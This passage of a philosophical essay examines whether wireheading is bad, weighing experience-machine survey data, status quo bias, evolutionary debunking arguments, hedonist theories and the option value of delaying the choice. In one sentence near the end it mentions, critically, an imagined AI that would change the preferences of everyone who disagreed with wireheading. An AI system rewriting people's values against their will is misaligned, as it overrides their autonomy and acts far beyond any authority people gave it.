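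The earlier self isn't a safe judge either. The anti-wirehead would refuse a cure, and if his present values always determined what he should want, we would have to agree that he shouldn't want one. Judging a change by current values tells a person which choice serves those values, but not whether the values are sound. A more ordinary case is a twenty-year-old who doesn't care about his health at seventy. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, discusses Derek Parfit's complaint that theories deriving all of a person's reasons from his desires can't explain why his future reasons should matter to him now. Shemmer thinks Parfit is partly right, because future reasons sometimes do have authority over present decisions.

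If later desires sometimes show that a refusal was wrong and sometimes don't, we need an argument about which ones do. The seventy-year-old's later desires seem to deserve more weight than the anti-wirehead's, but timing can't be the reason, since both come later. Beeker and his colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably tell legitimate changes of mind from inauthentic ones in people with severe illness. They also worry that doctors would call any unconventional choice inauthentic.

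As a compromise, a reader of Sotala's post suggested consulting both selves and using the more pessimistic score for each option. Suppose the earlier self values an ordinary year at 5.7 and a wireheaded one at 3, while the later self values them at 2 and 10. The lower score is 2 for the ordinary year and 3 for the wireheaded year, so wireheading wins. But these numbers only represent preferences, and dividing all of one self's scores by ten doesn't change his preferences. If we do this to the earlier self, the lower score becomes 0.57 for the ordinary year and 0.3 for the wireheaded year, so wireheading loses. To use the compromise, we would first have to decide how to compare the two selves' scores, which is much of what they disagree about.

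Both sides can accept a narrower claim. If someone refuses wireheading because he has a false belief about how it feels or what it leads to, or because he has reasoned badly, then correcting the error should change his mind by his own standards. The same goes for someone who accepts because of an error. Neither side should accept a correction that works by creating a craving, removing the person's other interests, or installing approval.

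A short trial could meet this standard if its effects wore off. The person would say beforehand what he expected to feel and why he was refusing. After the electrode was switched off, he would wait for any craving to fade and check that he still cared about the same things before saying whether he had been wrong to refuse. Somebody would have to guard against a lingering craving, which could make him say whatever would get the electrode switched on again.

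Someone who refused wireheading because he expected to feel empty would learn that he was wrong if he tried it and felt wonderful. But he might also report that it was even better than he had expected, and that he was still going home to see his daughter's school play.

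## Is widespread aversion evidence that wireheading is bad?

Many people have an opinion about wireheading without having tried it, and most of them seem to oppose it. Muflax suspended judgment partly because people he respected opposed it.

Widespread aversion to wireheading could give muflax evidence that it is bad in two ways. One diner who leaves the fish at a restaurant may just dislike fish, but if every diner leaves it, a newcomer should hesitate, even if he can't smell anything wrong. The fish may have gone off, and the others can tell. Or it may be fresh but cooked in a way that almost nobody likes, in which case he probably won't like it either. Similarly, people who feel the aversion to wireheading might be detecting a fact about what is good for people that muflax has missed. Or human minds might be so alike that other people's reactions reveal what he would find in himself if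 he looked properly.

Either way, the aversion is evidence that wireheading is bad only if it is more likely when wireheading is bad than when it isn't. If the diners left the fish because the waiter had just offered them free steak, they would have left it whether it was fresh or rotten, so the newcomer learns nothing about the fish from their leaving it.

### Are human minds alike enough?

muflax's expectation that wireheading is right for all humans or for none rested on their shared hardware. Neither the people who like the idea nor the people who hate it seemed to him neurologically unusual, and any other result, he wrote, would need "a really good explanation". One commenter replied that people will go on being baffled by each other's basic values until someone produces a general theory of them. Another thought it might be interesting to learn what in the brain or in evolution produces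 people who refuse, but that this wasn't muflax's question. muflax agreed that he hadn't asked it, but he did want to know why there seemed to be two kinds of mind.

His principle could undermine his own side. Suppose that 84 people in 100 refuse, that the right answer is the same for everyone, and that each person has a 60% chance of finding it. Each refusal then multiplies the odds that wireheading is wrong by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each acceptance divides them by 1.5. If the odds start out even, the 68 extra refusals raise them to 1.5⁶⁸, or nearly a trillion to one against wireheading. An opinion poll can't justify that much confidence. The calculation assumes that people reach their answers independently, but they have watched the same films and heard the same warnings about drugs. If one common cause produced all 84 refusals, they count for about as much as a single refusal.

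The principle is also doubtful, since left-handed people aren't mistaken just because most people are right-handed. On Byrnes's account, the brain changes each person's desires according to what they were thinking about when rewards arrived, so two brains built to the same plan can end up wanting different things. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018), a survey of 140 Americans about a version of Nozick's machine, offers some evidence of this. People who had felt depressed in the past week were more willing to enter, as were those interested in virtual reality. Weijers tested many traits without correcting for the number of tests, so some of these links may be chance. If they hold up, people's answers differ partly because their lives and tastes differ.

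Most people care about some things outside their own heads, so muflax should expect, before he examines his own motives, that he probably does too. This is a reason to distrust a quick report that he finds nothing in himself but predictions of reward. But better evidence about him in particular outweighs it. If he thinks hard about the rabbit and still doesn't mind which button he presses, other people's feelings about rabbits won't show that he secretly minds.

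### From refusing the machine to the value of reality

Most of the data concern Nozick's machine, not the electrode. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2014) gave Nozick's original scenario to 79 first-year marketing and philosophy students, and 66 (84%) refused. Professional philosophers answer similarly. *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, questioned 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. Of the 1,642 whose answers on the machine appear in PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 77% accepted or leaned towards not entering and 13% towards entering. In their *Editors' thoughts*, Bourget and Chalmers wonder whether they should have asked if entering is rational. muflax would have preferred that question, because he already knew that most people wouldn't enter and wanted to know whether they were right.

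To conclude from such figures that contact with reality is good for people, an opponent must also claim that people refuse because reality matters to them for its own sake, and that the best explanation of why it matters to so many people is that it really is valuable. Weijers and Nicholls (2018) reject this argument. They say that the large majority disappears when researchers remove confounding details from the scenario. They also say that people's answers change substantially when researchers change which life is familiar, which shouldn't happen if people were simply responding to the value of reality.

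The fact that something matters to people doesn't by itself show that it is valuable. Most people want to be rich, but hardly anyone concludes from this that a contented monk is making a mistake. In the restaurant example, we know how people can smell that fish is rotten. An opponent of wireheading would need to explain how people's aversion to something can indicate that it is bad, or at least show independently that people who feel such aversion tend to be right.

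Baber (2008), in *The Experience Machine Deconstructed*, argues that the thought experiment can't support any theory of what is good for a person, whatever people answer, because it assumes that a person's good consists in getting what he prefers. This may go too far, because someone can treat preferences as fallible evidence of what is good without thinking that they make it good. But if she is right about what the experiment assumes, the 16% of students who wanted to enter would have better lives inside, whatever the other 84% preferred.

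### What people were thinking of when they refused

Weijers asked his students to explain their choices. About a third of those who refused rejected the terms of the question, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Others said they had responsibilities to other people, although in Nozick's scenario everyone else can plug in too.

Training in philosophy doesn't seem to make people's answers much more reliable. Löhr (2019), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, tested whether philosophers are immune to the biases that affect other people. The philosophers gave inconsistent answers to different versions of the scenario, and did only slightly better than laypeople. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the laypeople either ignored a stipulation or imagined something that wasn't in the scenario. One philosopher wrote, "I cannot ignore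 my husband and son." So we can't simply treat the 77% in the PhilPapers survey as expert judgment.

Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, explains why telling people to ignore something may have so little effect. An intuition comes from a fast, unconscious comparison between the imagined case and the closest real experiences a person has had. Even if he is told that the machine never fails, the comparison still draws on his experience of machines that do. He feels the result but can't inspect the comparison, so he may sincerely give the wrong reason for his answer. With wireheading, the closest real case is probably drug addiction. muflax himself described wireheading as a vastly improved heroin. Someone who accepts every assurance about the perfected electrode may therefore still be reacting to heroin.

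### A preference for the life one already has

Status quo bias is an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Samuelson and Zeckhauser first demonstrated it in controlled experiments in 1988, according to Xiao, Lam and colleagues. In a simple case Weijers describes, researchers randomly gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar, then let them swap. About half should have received the thing they liked less, but only about 10% swapped. In another study, electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. One group was used to reliable, expensive power and the other to cheap, unreliable power. About 60% of each group preferred the combination they already had, and only 6% preferred the other group's.

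This reflects a common finding that people weigh a loss about twice as heavily as an equal gain. Suppose the machine offers 10 more units of pleasure than ordinary life but takes away 6 units of contact with reality, and suppose a person would value the two kinds of unit equally if he had no bias. He ought to enter. But if he doubles the loss, entering scores 10 − 12 = −2, so he stays out. If he had started inside, leaving would score 6 − 20 = −14, so he would stay there too.

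This suggests what philosophers call a reversal test, which makes the machine the status quo and checks whether people still prefer reality. In 2010, Felipe De Brigard told students that their whole life so far had taken place inside a machine and asked whether they wanted to leave. In different versions, the life outside was in a maximum-security prison, was that of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, or was described only as not at all like the one they knew. Basil Smith later put a similar choice to a more varied group and put more emphasis on having to start life afresh. The last two rows of the table come from Weijers's later surveys, in which people chose whether to enter a machine permanently.

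| The choice | Who answered | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| De Brigard: stay, or leave for prison | 24 students | 87% |
| De Brigard: stay, or leave for Monaco | About 24 students | 50% |
| De Brigard: stay, or leave for an unfamiliar life | Students | 59% |
| Smith: stay, or leave and start afresh | A mixed group in two countries | 71% |
| Weijers: enter | 140 Americans | 42% |
| Weijers: enter after family and friends have entered their own machines | 101 Americans | 68% |

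The prison result is weak evidence of how much people favor the status quo, since they have an obvious reason to avoid prison. The Monaco result is more surprising because half the students stayed even though leaving would have brought both reality and a more pleasant life. De Brigard concluded that people are attached to the life they have been living, whether or not it is real. He still holds this view in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), where he adds that users of virtual worlds such as Second Life find meaning there.

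Smith had a different explanation. Anyone who left for Monaco would lose everyone he knew, and wanting to keep one's friends isn't irrational. Weijers tested this with the two surveys in the last rows of the table. The machine was private, so users would meet no real people inside, but they would seem to meet improved versions of the people they loved. Willingness to enter was 26 percentage points higher when their real family and friends had already gone into machines of their own. Weijers concludes in *There's No Place Like Home* (2019) that people care less about reality than about other people, and he asks whether wanting to keep existing relationships is a bias.

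I think Smith is right that it needn't be one. If a woman stays out of the machine because her husband is outside, she has a good reason. But that reason depends on her husband, so it wouldn't show that living in reality is valuable for muflax. The electrode would be even worse for her than the machine, which would at least give her the impression of his company.

### Advice for Boris

In De Brigard's version, status quo bias favors the machine. Weijers tried to balance this bias by asking students to choose for a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all of Boris's most enjoyable experiences took place in the machine. He must now live permanently in either the machine or reality, and he won't remember choosing. About 55% of the students said the machine would be best for him, whereas only 16% had chosen Nozick's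 machine for themselves.

Status quo bias explains only part of that difference. According to Weijers's breakdown of the study, rewriting the scenario to remove various distractions raised acceptance by 16 percentage points. Choosing for a stranger raised it by another 12, and dividing the stranger's past equally between machine and reality raised it by 12 more. In an earlier version of the experiment, 75 of 124 students chose the machine with the equal division and 45 of 93 chose it without, also a difference of about 12 points. Status quo bias may also account for some of the difference between choosing for oneself and choosing for a stranger. Weijers thinks we are more rational about strangers because we are more detached. We may also just be more careless about a stranger's contact with reality.

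Smith doubted that surveys could settle any of this, because someone filling in a questionnaire isn't in the state of mind of a person who really has to decide. Buscicchi (2021), in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, sides with Weijers, who regards this distance from a real decision as an advantage because it gives people's emotions less influence. But if the aversion is supposed to detect something, we can't assume that less emotion makes it more accurate unless we know whether the detection depends on the emotion.

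### When both lives are equally pleasant

*Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland 2017; the journal now lists the author as Cosker-Rowland) defends the intuition against these studies. In Weijers's scenario, the machine offers Boris much more pleasure than reality does, so someone could think that reality is good for him but that the extra pleasure is worth more. De Brigard's results also fit this view, since more people stayed in the machine to avoid prison than to avoid Monaco.

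Rowland therefore told 81 people, recruited online, that Boris would be equally happy either way. Seventy-three (90%) said he should choose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had apparently ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant. The survey had no box for "it makes no difference", which is the answer a hedonist should give. But participants also explained their answers, and only one of the 73 said the choice made no difference. Most said that reality mattered in itself.

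Buscicchi objects that Boris gives up no pleasure by choosing reality in this version, so anyone who thinks there is even a 1% chance that reality is worth something has a reason to choose it for him. A hedonist with slight doubts would give the same answer as someone who values truth more than life. This objection doesn't explain why most participants said that reality mattered in itself, but it does show that we can't infer from their answers how much it mattered to them. Wireheading offers an enormous amount of pleasure in exchange for nearly everything else, so all 73 people could believe that reality has some value and still take the electrode.

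In 2018, Stevenson (not the emotivist) proposed that people who answer these questions are working out what they would gain and lose from each option, rather than reporting intuitions about what is valuable. This would explain how the same person could give apparently conflicting answers. Suppose he gives equal weight to pleasure and to worldly good. A year in the machine has 8 units of pleasure and no worldly good, an ordinary year has 5 of pleasure and 6 of worldly good, and a year in prison has 1 of pleasure and 3 of worldly good. Averaging the two, the machine scores 4, the ordinary year 5.5 and prison 2. He would refuse to leave an ordinary life for the machine, but if he were already inside, he would refuse to leave it for prison, without any change in his values.

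The proposal explains the Monaco responses less well, because that case offers more pleasure as well as reality, unless the students also considered the friends they would lose. If they did, Stevenson and Smith can both be right. We could then learn a good deal from the surveys about what people are willing to trade, but the 84% refusal rate would not show that those who refused had recognized that pleasure isn't enough.

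### Closer to the electrode

Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) also ran a short version of Nozick's scenario, and 71% of their participants refused it. Acceptance rose from 29% to 53% when they replaced the tank with a pill, taken every day for life, that would make a person's experiences almost exclusively pleasurable and do no long-term damage to his health. Buscicchi thinks we shouldn't compare the two results, because someone who takes the pill gives up feelings that suit his situation, such as grief at a funeral, but keeps his contact with reality.

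That makes the pill less useful for testing the value of reality but more useful for thinking about wireheading, which doesn't require deception either. About half of the participants were willing to take pleasure straight from a chemical, which suggests that many people don't mind artificial pleasure. But the pill would presumably let them keep their jobs and families, and permanent bliss might not.

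The survey closest to wireheading is by Inglis (2021), who removed the imaginary world from Nozick's machine. Her machine gives a constant heroin-like high, and every sentient being is plugged into one. She asked people at a Chinese university whether this was a good future that we should want to achieve, and 5.3% said yes.

This doesn't show that 95% of people reject wireheading for themselves, because Inglis asked about the future of the whole world. Someone might want bliss for himself without wanting everyone else to have it, and a world in which nobody does anything may raise moral worries that one person's bliss doesn't. Participants may also have imagined that the machine would be boring, which contradicts the description, or found the picture disgusting. None of these researchers asked people whether they would choose permanent bliss, and nothing else, for themselves. We can only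 guess at their answers from the responses to the pill and the universal machine, but people seem to object less to the artificial source of the pleasure than to the disappearance of everything else. Muflax can consider that objection without sharing their aversion.

### Would evolution have made us averse anyway?

An animal that spent most of its time stimulating its own pleasure would eat less, mate less and neglect its young, so it would leave fewer descendants than an animal that disliked such stimulation. Natural selection would therefore favour an aversion to it, whether or not it was bad for the animal. If the human aversion to wireheading arose this way, we would expect to find it even if there were nothing wrong with wireheading, so the aversion is not evidence that wireheading is bad. This is a debunking argument, which attributes a belief or feeling to a cause unrelated to whether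 it is correct.

An evolutionary origin doesn't by itself discredit a feeling. People with no fear of heights presumably fell off cliffs more often, so selection favoured the fearful. The fear is a good guide because it helped people survive by keeping them away from deadly falls. The aversion to wireheading, by contrast, would have spread because wireheaded creatures have few offspring, which doesn't mean that their lives are bad. Contraception also leaves people with fewer descendants, but most people don't conclude that it is bad for the person who uses it.

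Contraception also casts doubt on the evolutionary explanation itself, since selection evidently hasn't made us averse to everything that leaves us with fewer children. None of our ancestors ever had the chance to refuse a brain electrode. And if selection had given mammals a specific dislike of stimulating their own brains, Olds's rats should have shown it, but they had no aversion that stopped them.

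It is more plausible that selection gave people strong attachments to their children, their friends and their standing in a group, and that they dislike wireheading because it would take these away. This aversion is harder to debunk. A father may learn that he loves his daughter because parents who loved their children left more descendants. But he doesn't love her as a means of having descendants, and the explanation gives him no reason to stop loving her or to think the electrode is harmless. His love gives him a reason to refuse the electrode, but muflax shares that reason only if he has similar attachments.

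So the debunking argument makes the number of refusals weaker evidence that wireheading is bad, especially when we add status quo bias, the memory of real drugs and the wish not to abandon one's family. It doesn't show that everyone who refuses is mistaken. Suppose muflax starts with even odds that wireheading is bad. He thinks widespread aversion would have a probability of 0.9 if wireheading were bad and 0.8 if it weren't, since these other causes would produce most of the aversion anyway. Learning that the aversion is widespread multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, which raises the probability that wireheading is bad from 50% to about 53%. These figures are only illustrative, but someone who wants the aversion to count for much more has to explain why it would be rare if wireheading were harmless.

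The same reasoning applies to the appeal of pleasure. Creatures that enjoyed food and sex and sought them out left more descendants than creatures that didn't care. Selection would have made pleasure seem worth having whether or not it was good. If muflax dismisses other people's aversion because evolution would have produced it anyway, he can't treat his own attraction to bliss as evidence that bliss is good. Hedonists usually reply that evolution only determined which things please us, and that anyone who feels pleasure can tell directly that it is good. Their opponents can say that they see just as directly that a life of nothing but pleasure would be bad, though muflax has said that he doesn't see this.

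## Does the case for wireheading rest on anything firmer?

Hedonists and their opponents could keep telling each other what they see directly without giving each other a reason. If "boo" begs the question against muflax, then "it would feel wonderful, so you should want it" may beg the question against his critics, who already know that it would feel wonderful but want other things too.

### Reward as the goal to fall back on

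One of muflax's critics accused him of treating reward as the obvious default when nobody can justify any other goal. The critic pointed out that people who decide nothing matters have gone on to do many strange things, and maximising reward is only one of them. He also asked why valuing the world for the feelings in it should make more sense than valuing anything else about it. Another participant saw no particular reason either to become orgasmium or to avoid it.

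Someone else rewrote muflax's whole post with punishment in place of reward. The parodist proposed finding all of the brain's punishment circuitry and stimulating it directly, and asked for a good argument against this "painium". muflax would presumably answer that painium feels terrible. But he had asked his critics how they know that something is a value, and the parodist could ask him the same question.

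Most people would find that question silly if it were about agony, because anyone who has had a kidney stone knows what is wrong with agony. Hedonists have tried to base an argument on that knowledge.

### Feeling that pleasure is good

The philosopher Sharon Hewitt Rawlette tried this in her dissertation, *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism* (2008), written as Sharon Hewitt. Her later book on the subject is *The feeling of value* (2016). Her argument is roughly this.

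1. All pleasant experiences share a felt quality, and all unpleasant ones share an opposite quality.
2. The first quality is goodness and the second is badness. We get our concepts of good and bad from feeling them, much as we get our concept of red from seeing it.
3. So only experiences can be good or bad in themselves. Anything else is good only if it leads to good experiences.

There is some evidence for the first step. Patients on morphine often say that they still feel the pain but no longer mind it, which suggests that the badness is separate from the burning or stabbing. Stimulating certain parts of the brain causes euphoria that isn't about anything, so the goodness seems to belong to the feeling itself. Pleasure also seems to be more than a way of behaving. One patient smiled and laughed when a researcher stimulated a supposed "pleasure region" of her brain, until she said angrily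 that she was fed up and did not enjoy it. Critics object that different pleasures feel nothing alike. Hewitt Rawlette replies that pleasantness may be like volume, which the sounds of a flute and a drill both have.

The second step faces G. E. Moore's "open question" argument. If "good" just meant "pleasant", then "Is pleasure good?" would be as pointless as "Are pleasant things pleasant?", but people can discuss it for hours. Hewitt Rawlette answers that "good" often means good on the whole. Cough medicine may taste pleasant and still harm a child who drinks the bottle. An ascetic who calls pleasure bad may mean only that something else outweighs it. If he insists that pleasure isn't good at all, she thinks he contradicts himself, probably because he has mistaken his bad feelings about pleasure for a property of pleasure.

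This is a reasonable defence of the claim that pleasure is good. In a December 2022 essay, Joe Carlsmith argues that it still confuses feeling good with being good. He imagines a nihilist, someone who thinks nothing is worth pursuing, who grants that pleasure feels good and that he can't be wrong about how it feels. The nihilist says he has only described a feeling, and asks why it follows that anyone should promote it. Hewitt Rawlette's best answer is that no one can fully describe the feeling without mentioning that it is worth having. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sharon Hewitt Rawlette on why pleasure and pain are the only things that intrinsically matter*, she speaks of a feeling of "ought-to-be-ness". It is hard to deny that feelings have this kind of value built in while suffering severe pain, such as that of a kidney stone.

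If she is right about that, a person who attends closely to his pleasure may find that it ought to exist. But he won't find that friendship has no value apart from pleasure, because he isn't attending to friendship. The word "only" in the third step comes from her definition of goodness as a felt quality. As Carlsmith says, being directly acquainted with pleasure does little to help us decide whether that definition is correct.

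The definition also wouldn't move someone who cares about other things. Carlsmith describes a physicist called Phoebe, who would rather live with her real family and understand real physics than have a somewhat more pleasant life in an experience machine. If someone persuaded her that "good" applies only to a felt quality, she could call her work worthwhile instead of good, without changing what she wants.

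Hewitt Rawlette would reply that Phoebe's valuing physics doesn't make physics valuable. She credits the philosopher Matthew Silverstein with noticing that Nozick moved, without argument, from what "matters to" people to what simply "matters". The criticism is fair, but muflax also needs an argument to move from "reward matters to me" to "reward matters".

Hewitt Rawlette is herself tempted to value things other than pleasure. She told 80,000 Hours that the idea of machines in nonstop pleasure at first struck her as morally repugnant, though she doubts that reaction. When the interviewer asked for the best objection to her view, she named love. She is strongly drawn to the idea that truly caring for another person has value beyond the pleasure it brings, but she suspects this is only a preference, because she can't see how anyone could know about such a value.

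### The only value we can be sure of

Neil Sinhababu (2024), in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, bases his main argument on that question of knowledge. He concedes that hedonism is counterintuitive, but he distrusts moral intuitions in general. He reasons as follows.

1. When two people disagree about a basic moral question, at least one of them is wrong.
2. People have disagreed about basic moral questions on a huge scale.
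3. So the usual ways of forming moral beliefs produce a great deal of error, and we should keep only the beliefs that come from a reliable process.
4. Looking inward at our own experience is a reliable process, and people who do it find that pleasure is good.
5. No other process that gives us moral beliefs is reliable.

To illustrate the second step, Sinhababu recalls the end of the *Odyssey*, where Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for being insolent and sleeping with his mother's suitors. Homer tells this as a small part of a happy ending. Sinhababu calls a process reliable if most of the beliefs it produces are true. He thinks introspection is reliable because people are rarely wrong about things like how bright a lemon looks to them, and he compares noticing that pleasure is good to noticing that brightness. When he occasionally doubts that pleasure is good, he eats or drinks something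 pleasant and becomes convinced again.

Some of muflax's critics would reject his first step. One told him that people simply value different things. If so, neither side in a disagreement about wireheading has to be wrong. Sinhababu assumes that moral facts are objective and says he can't do justice to the alternatives.

The fourth step is also doubtful. The shorter essay *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism* compares it to Galileo's trusting his telescope about Jupiter's moons because it worked on distant things on earth. But a moon is a visible object, just as a ship is. Carlsmith points out that brightness is part of how yellow looks, whereas it is still disputed whether "this ought to exist" is part of how pleasure feels. A good record of judging how lemons look doesn't settle that dispute.

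Even if all five steps are correct, they don't show that only pleasure is good. Learning that a belief came from an unreliable process removes a reason to hold it, but doesn't make it false. Suppose that, with all intuitions set aside, friendship, knowledge, freedom and achievement each have a 30% chance of being good in themselves, independently of one another. The chance that none of them is good in itself is 0.7⁴, or about 24%, so at least one of them probably is. These figures are invented, but a hedonist needs an argument for much lower ones. In the 2024 paper, Sinhababu says only that we should doubt other values. In the shorter essay he goes further and concludes that pleasure is "probably the only good thing".

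He supports this by appealing to simplicity. Chemists concluded that water is H₂O without testing all the water in the world, and since pleasure is the only good we have found by a reliable process, he thinks the simplest conclusion is that pleasure and goodness are the same thing. But chemists could have tested a sample that turned out to be something else. Introspection, as he says himself, yields beliefs only about experience. If introspection is our only way to detect value, we would find value only in experience even if other things had value too, so we shouldn't conclude from what we find that nothing else does.

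Sinhababu has a second argument that would justify the "only". He thinks that feelings such as hope and delight represent things as good, in the way that a visual experience represents a shape, and that good things are those about which such feelings would be accurate for every possible being. Different things cause delight in different beings, so he proposes that a feeling is accurate when it resembles its object, as empathy is accurate when you feel what your friend feels. Pleasure resembles only pleasure in this way, so he concludes that pleasure is goodness. But most feelings don't seem to work like empathy. Fear of a tiger is accurate because the tiger is dangerous, not because the tiger is afraid. He could answer that a tiger isn't dangerous to every possible being, so fear isn't universal in the way that morality requires. But then the argument depends on that requirement, and someone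 who thinks that people just value different things has no reason to accept it.

Sinhababu doesn't claim that Phoebe would get into the machine if she accepted all this, because his analysis of moral concepts doesn't connect them with motivation or with reasons to act. She could agree that pleasure is the only moral good and remain as devoted to physics as before. The argument also doesn't imply that muflax should choose the electrode for himself. Sinhababu thinks it favours utilitarianism, the view that we should aim at the most pleasure for everyone, because anyone's pleasure is as good as muflax's. Hewitt Rawlette reaches the same conclusion. If muflax could relieve the suffering of a hundred people by staying out, both of them might have to tell him to stay out.

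### Desires that happiness has shaped

In a 2000 article defending happiness against Nozick's experience machine, Silverstein argued that what makes us happy shapes our desires for other things. Real friends and true beliefs usually make people happier than false ones do, so people learn to want them. On this view, hedonists can explain why people refuse the machine, and the refusal doesn't show that anything besides happiness is good.

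This explanation is plausible, but it fits the opposite theory equally well. Someone who thinks friendship is good in itself would also expect friends to make people happy, and people to want friends partly as a result. We also can't infer what a desire is for from how it arose. Byrnes's child learned to want candy through reward, but she wants the candy, not the reward.

Silverstein's point could still change some people's minds. A man who has always wanted a promotion might realise that he wanted it only because success had made him happy before, and might stop caring about it if he learned that the new job would make him miserable. But a father who learned that he came to love his daughter because of past happiness would have no more reason to stop loving her than if he learned that he loved her because of evolution.

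Hewitt Rawlette also argues that, in the actual world, people who value things other than pleasure for their own sake bring about more pleasure than people who value only pleasure. A hedonist should therefore be glad that the father loves his daughter. This removes much of the conflict between hedonism and ordinary life, but it depends on how the actual world works. muflax's procedure supplies every enjoyable feeling directly, so none of the father's own happiness would depend on his love for his daughter. To argue that he would still lose something good, we need a reason that doesn't depend on his pleasure. Denying that loss requires one of the arguments that we have just found inadequate.

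### Bliss with something left to do

Some defenders of artificial happiness don't want the strict version. David Pearce, in *Wirehead Hedonism versus paradise engineering*, calls the lever-pressing rat a disastrous misconception of what is possible. He wants genetic engineering to replace suffering with lifelong "gradients" of well-being, so people would still feel better at some times than others but would never feel bad. He expects them to be curious, clever and kind. The page opens with the Dalai Lama's remark at a 2005 neuroscience congress that he would be the first patient for an electrode that removed negative emotions, if it was riskless and left his intelligence and critical mind unimpaired.

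People who never suffer might ignore danger. Hewitt Rawlette describes how the doctor Paul Brand made gloves and socks with pressure sensors for leprosy patients who had lost the feeling in their hands and feet. The sensors warned them when they were injuring themselves, but the patients carried on. When Brand's team made the warnings painful, the patients switched the system off. This is evidence that information alone doesn't motivate people enough. Pearce could reply that a sharp drop from great happiness to mild happiness is a feeling, not just information, though nobody knows whether it would make someone pull their hand off a hot stove in time.

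In *Wireheading Done Right*, Andrés Gómez-Emilsson of the Qualia Research Institute offers a more detailed design. He distinguishes three kinds of euphoria: fast, as with exercise or stimulants; slow, as with a hug or opioids; and spiritual, which concerns how a person sees life as a whole. Someone who could switch on just one kind would tend to get stuck. He would therefore rewire the brain so that each kind, once enjoyed, temporarily weakens and makes the next easier to reach. He imagines two friends, Leona and Link, who wake up full of energy and work hard at making others happy, spend the afternoon in strange and creative states of mind, and relax completely at night. They keep learning and never crave the state they have just left.

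Many of the usual objections don't apply to Leona's life, because she has friends and projects, and she could go to her daughter's wedding and enjoy it. Suppose she gets 9 units of pleasure a year and keeps the 6 units of worldly good in an ordinary year. With the weights used earlier, the three lives compare as follows.

| Weight on pleasure | Ordinary year | Leona's year | Wireheaded year |
|---|---|---|---|
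| 0.3 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 3 |
| 6/11 | 5.45 | 7.64 | 5.45 |
| 1 | 5 | 9 | 10 |

Leona's year is better than the ordinary year for anyone who gives pleasure any weight, and better than the electrode for anyone who gives it a weight below 6/7. At muflax's weight of about 6/11, it is much better than either. So a person can reject strict wireheading without rejecting artificial happiness.

But a person who cares only about pleasure still prefers the electrode, 10 to 9, and nothing in either proposal shows that he is wrong. Gómez-Emilsson objects to a single unchanging euphoria mainly because people in that state would do badly in a competitive economy and lose out to others who cared nothing for happiness. But muflax stipulated that the procedure works, and we can add machines that look after the wirehead for as long as he lives. Boredom is not an objection either, since Pearce says that stimulation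 of the brain's pleasure centres "never palls". If Leona's life still seems better than the wirehead's, although it contains less pleasure, something other than pleasure is making it seem better, and a hedonist has to call that judgment a mistake.

### Who has to prove what?

muflax asked for a reason why wireheading would be bad, as though it would be fine unless somebody produced one. He could equally have asked for a reason why it would be good. One commenter noticed the stalemate: muflax couldn't explain to him why wireheading counted as a win, and he couldn't explain to muflax why, for him, it didn't.

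Neither of them owes the other an explanation for his own choice, but each owes one for any claim he makes about the other. A critic who says wireheading would be bad for muflax has to show this from premises muflax can accept. A hedonist who says Phoebe is wrong to refuse has to do the same for Phoebe, and the arguments of Hewitt Rawlette, Sinhababu and Silverstein don't do it. denisbider has the most to prove, since he imagined an AI that would change the preferences of everyone who disagreed.

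Nearly everyone agrees that pleasure is good, but that doesn't give hedonists less to prove, because it doesn't support their further claim that nothing else is good. Their opponents don't have less to prove just because they are defending life as it is, either, since people would defend whatever life they were used to.

muflax was right to suspend judgment, but he tested only the arguments against wireheading by asking how anyone knows that a thing is valuable. If he had asked the same about reward, the arguments in favour would have gone on his list of weak ones too.

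## Which objections start from what he already accepts?

muflax did have one worry about wireheading himself. It might be awesome, he wrote, but he might miss something and end up in "a local maximum instead of a global one". A climber in fog who only ever walks uphill will reach a summit, but it may be a foothill, and he would have to go down again to get to the mountain. A wirehead might likewise be stuck with the best bliss available on the day of his operation. This worry passes the first of the four tests, since a person who cares only about feeling good can share it. Some other objections also start from things muflax cares about, or might.

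### Better bliss later

Suppose muflax expects to live for forty more years. With the illustrative figures, an ordinary year gives him 5 units of pleasure and a wireheaded year 10, so wireheading today is worth 400. Researchers may find a method worth 15 a year within the next decade, but nobody can upgrade an existing wirehead. If he waits ten years and the new method arrives, he gets 10 × 5 + 30 × 15 = 500. If it doesn't arrive, he uses the old procedure and gets 10 × 5 + 30 × 10 = 350. If the new method arrives with probability p, waiting is worth 350 + 150p, which is more than 400 when p is above 1/3.

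Environmental economists use the same reasoning about forests. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes a forest that a government can keep or turn into farmland. The government knows what the crops would be worth but not what the forest is worth, and it can clear the forest later but can't bring it back. If it will learn more by waiting, waiting may be better even when present estimates favor clearing. The quasi-option value is the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of the best choice the government could commit to now. If p is 1/2, waiting is worth 425 to muflax and wireheading now is worth 400, so his quasi-option value is 25.

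Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that in the original forest model, the information arrives with time whatever the government does. Research on the better electrode will likewise continue whether or not muflax waits. The argument therefore depends on the ban on upgrades. If surgeons could replace the electrode, he could wirehead today and leave instructions to upgrade it later. He would then get 550 if the new method arrived and 400 if it didn't, which is 50 more than waiting in both cases.

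The case for waiting also weakens as he gets older. With thirty years left, he should wait another ten only if the chance of a better method is above 1/2. With twenty left, waiting would be no better than going ahead now, even if a better method were certain to arrive. Someone who expected to live for a thousand years should wait ten years even if the chance were only a little more than 1%.

Waiting also causes irreversible losses. The OECD makes this point about climate policy: postponing action avoids spending that may prove unnecessary, but lets the warming continue. muflax can't get back a decade at 5 a year, and he might die during it. If he has a 5% chance of dying by the end of the decade, wireheaded or not, the chance of a better method has to be above about 35% to justify waiting, instead of 33%.

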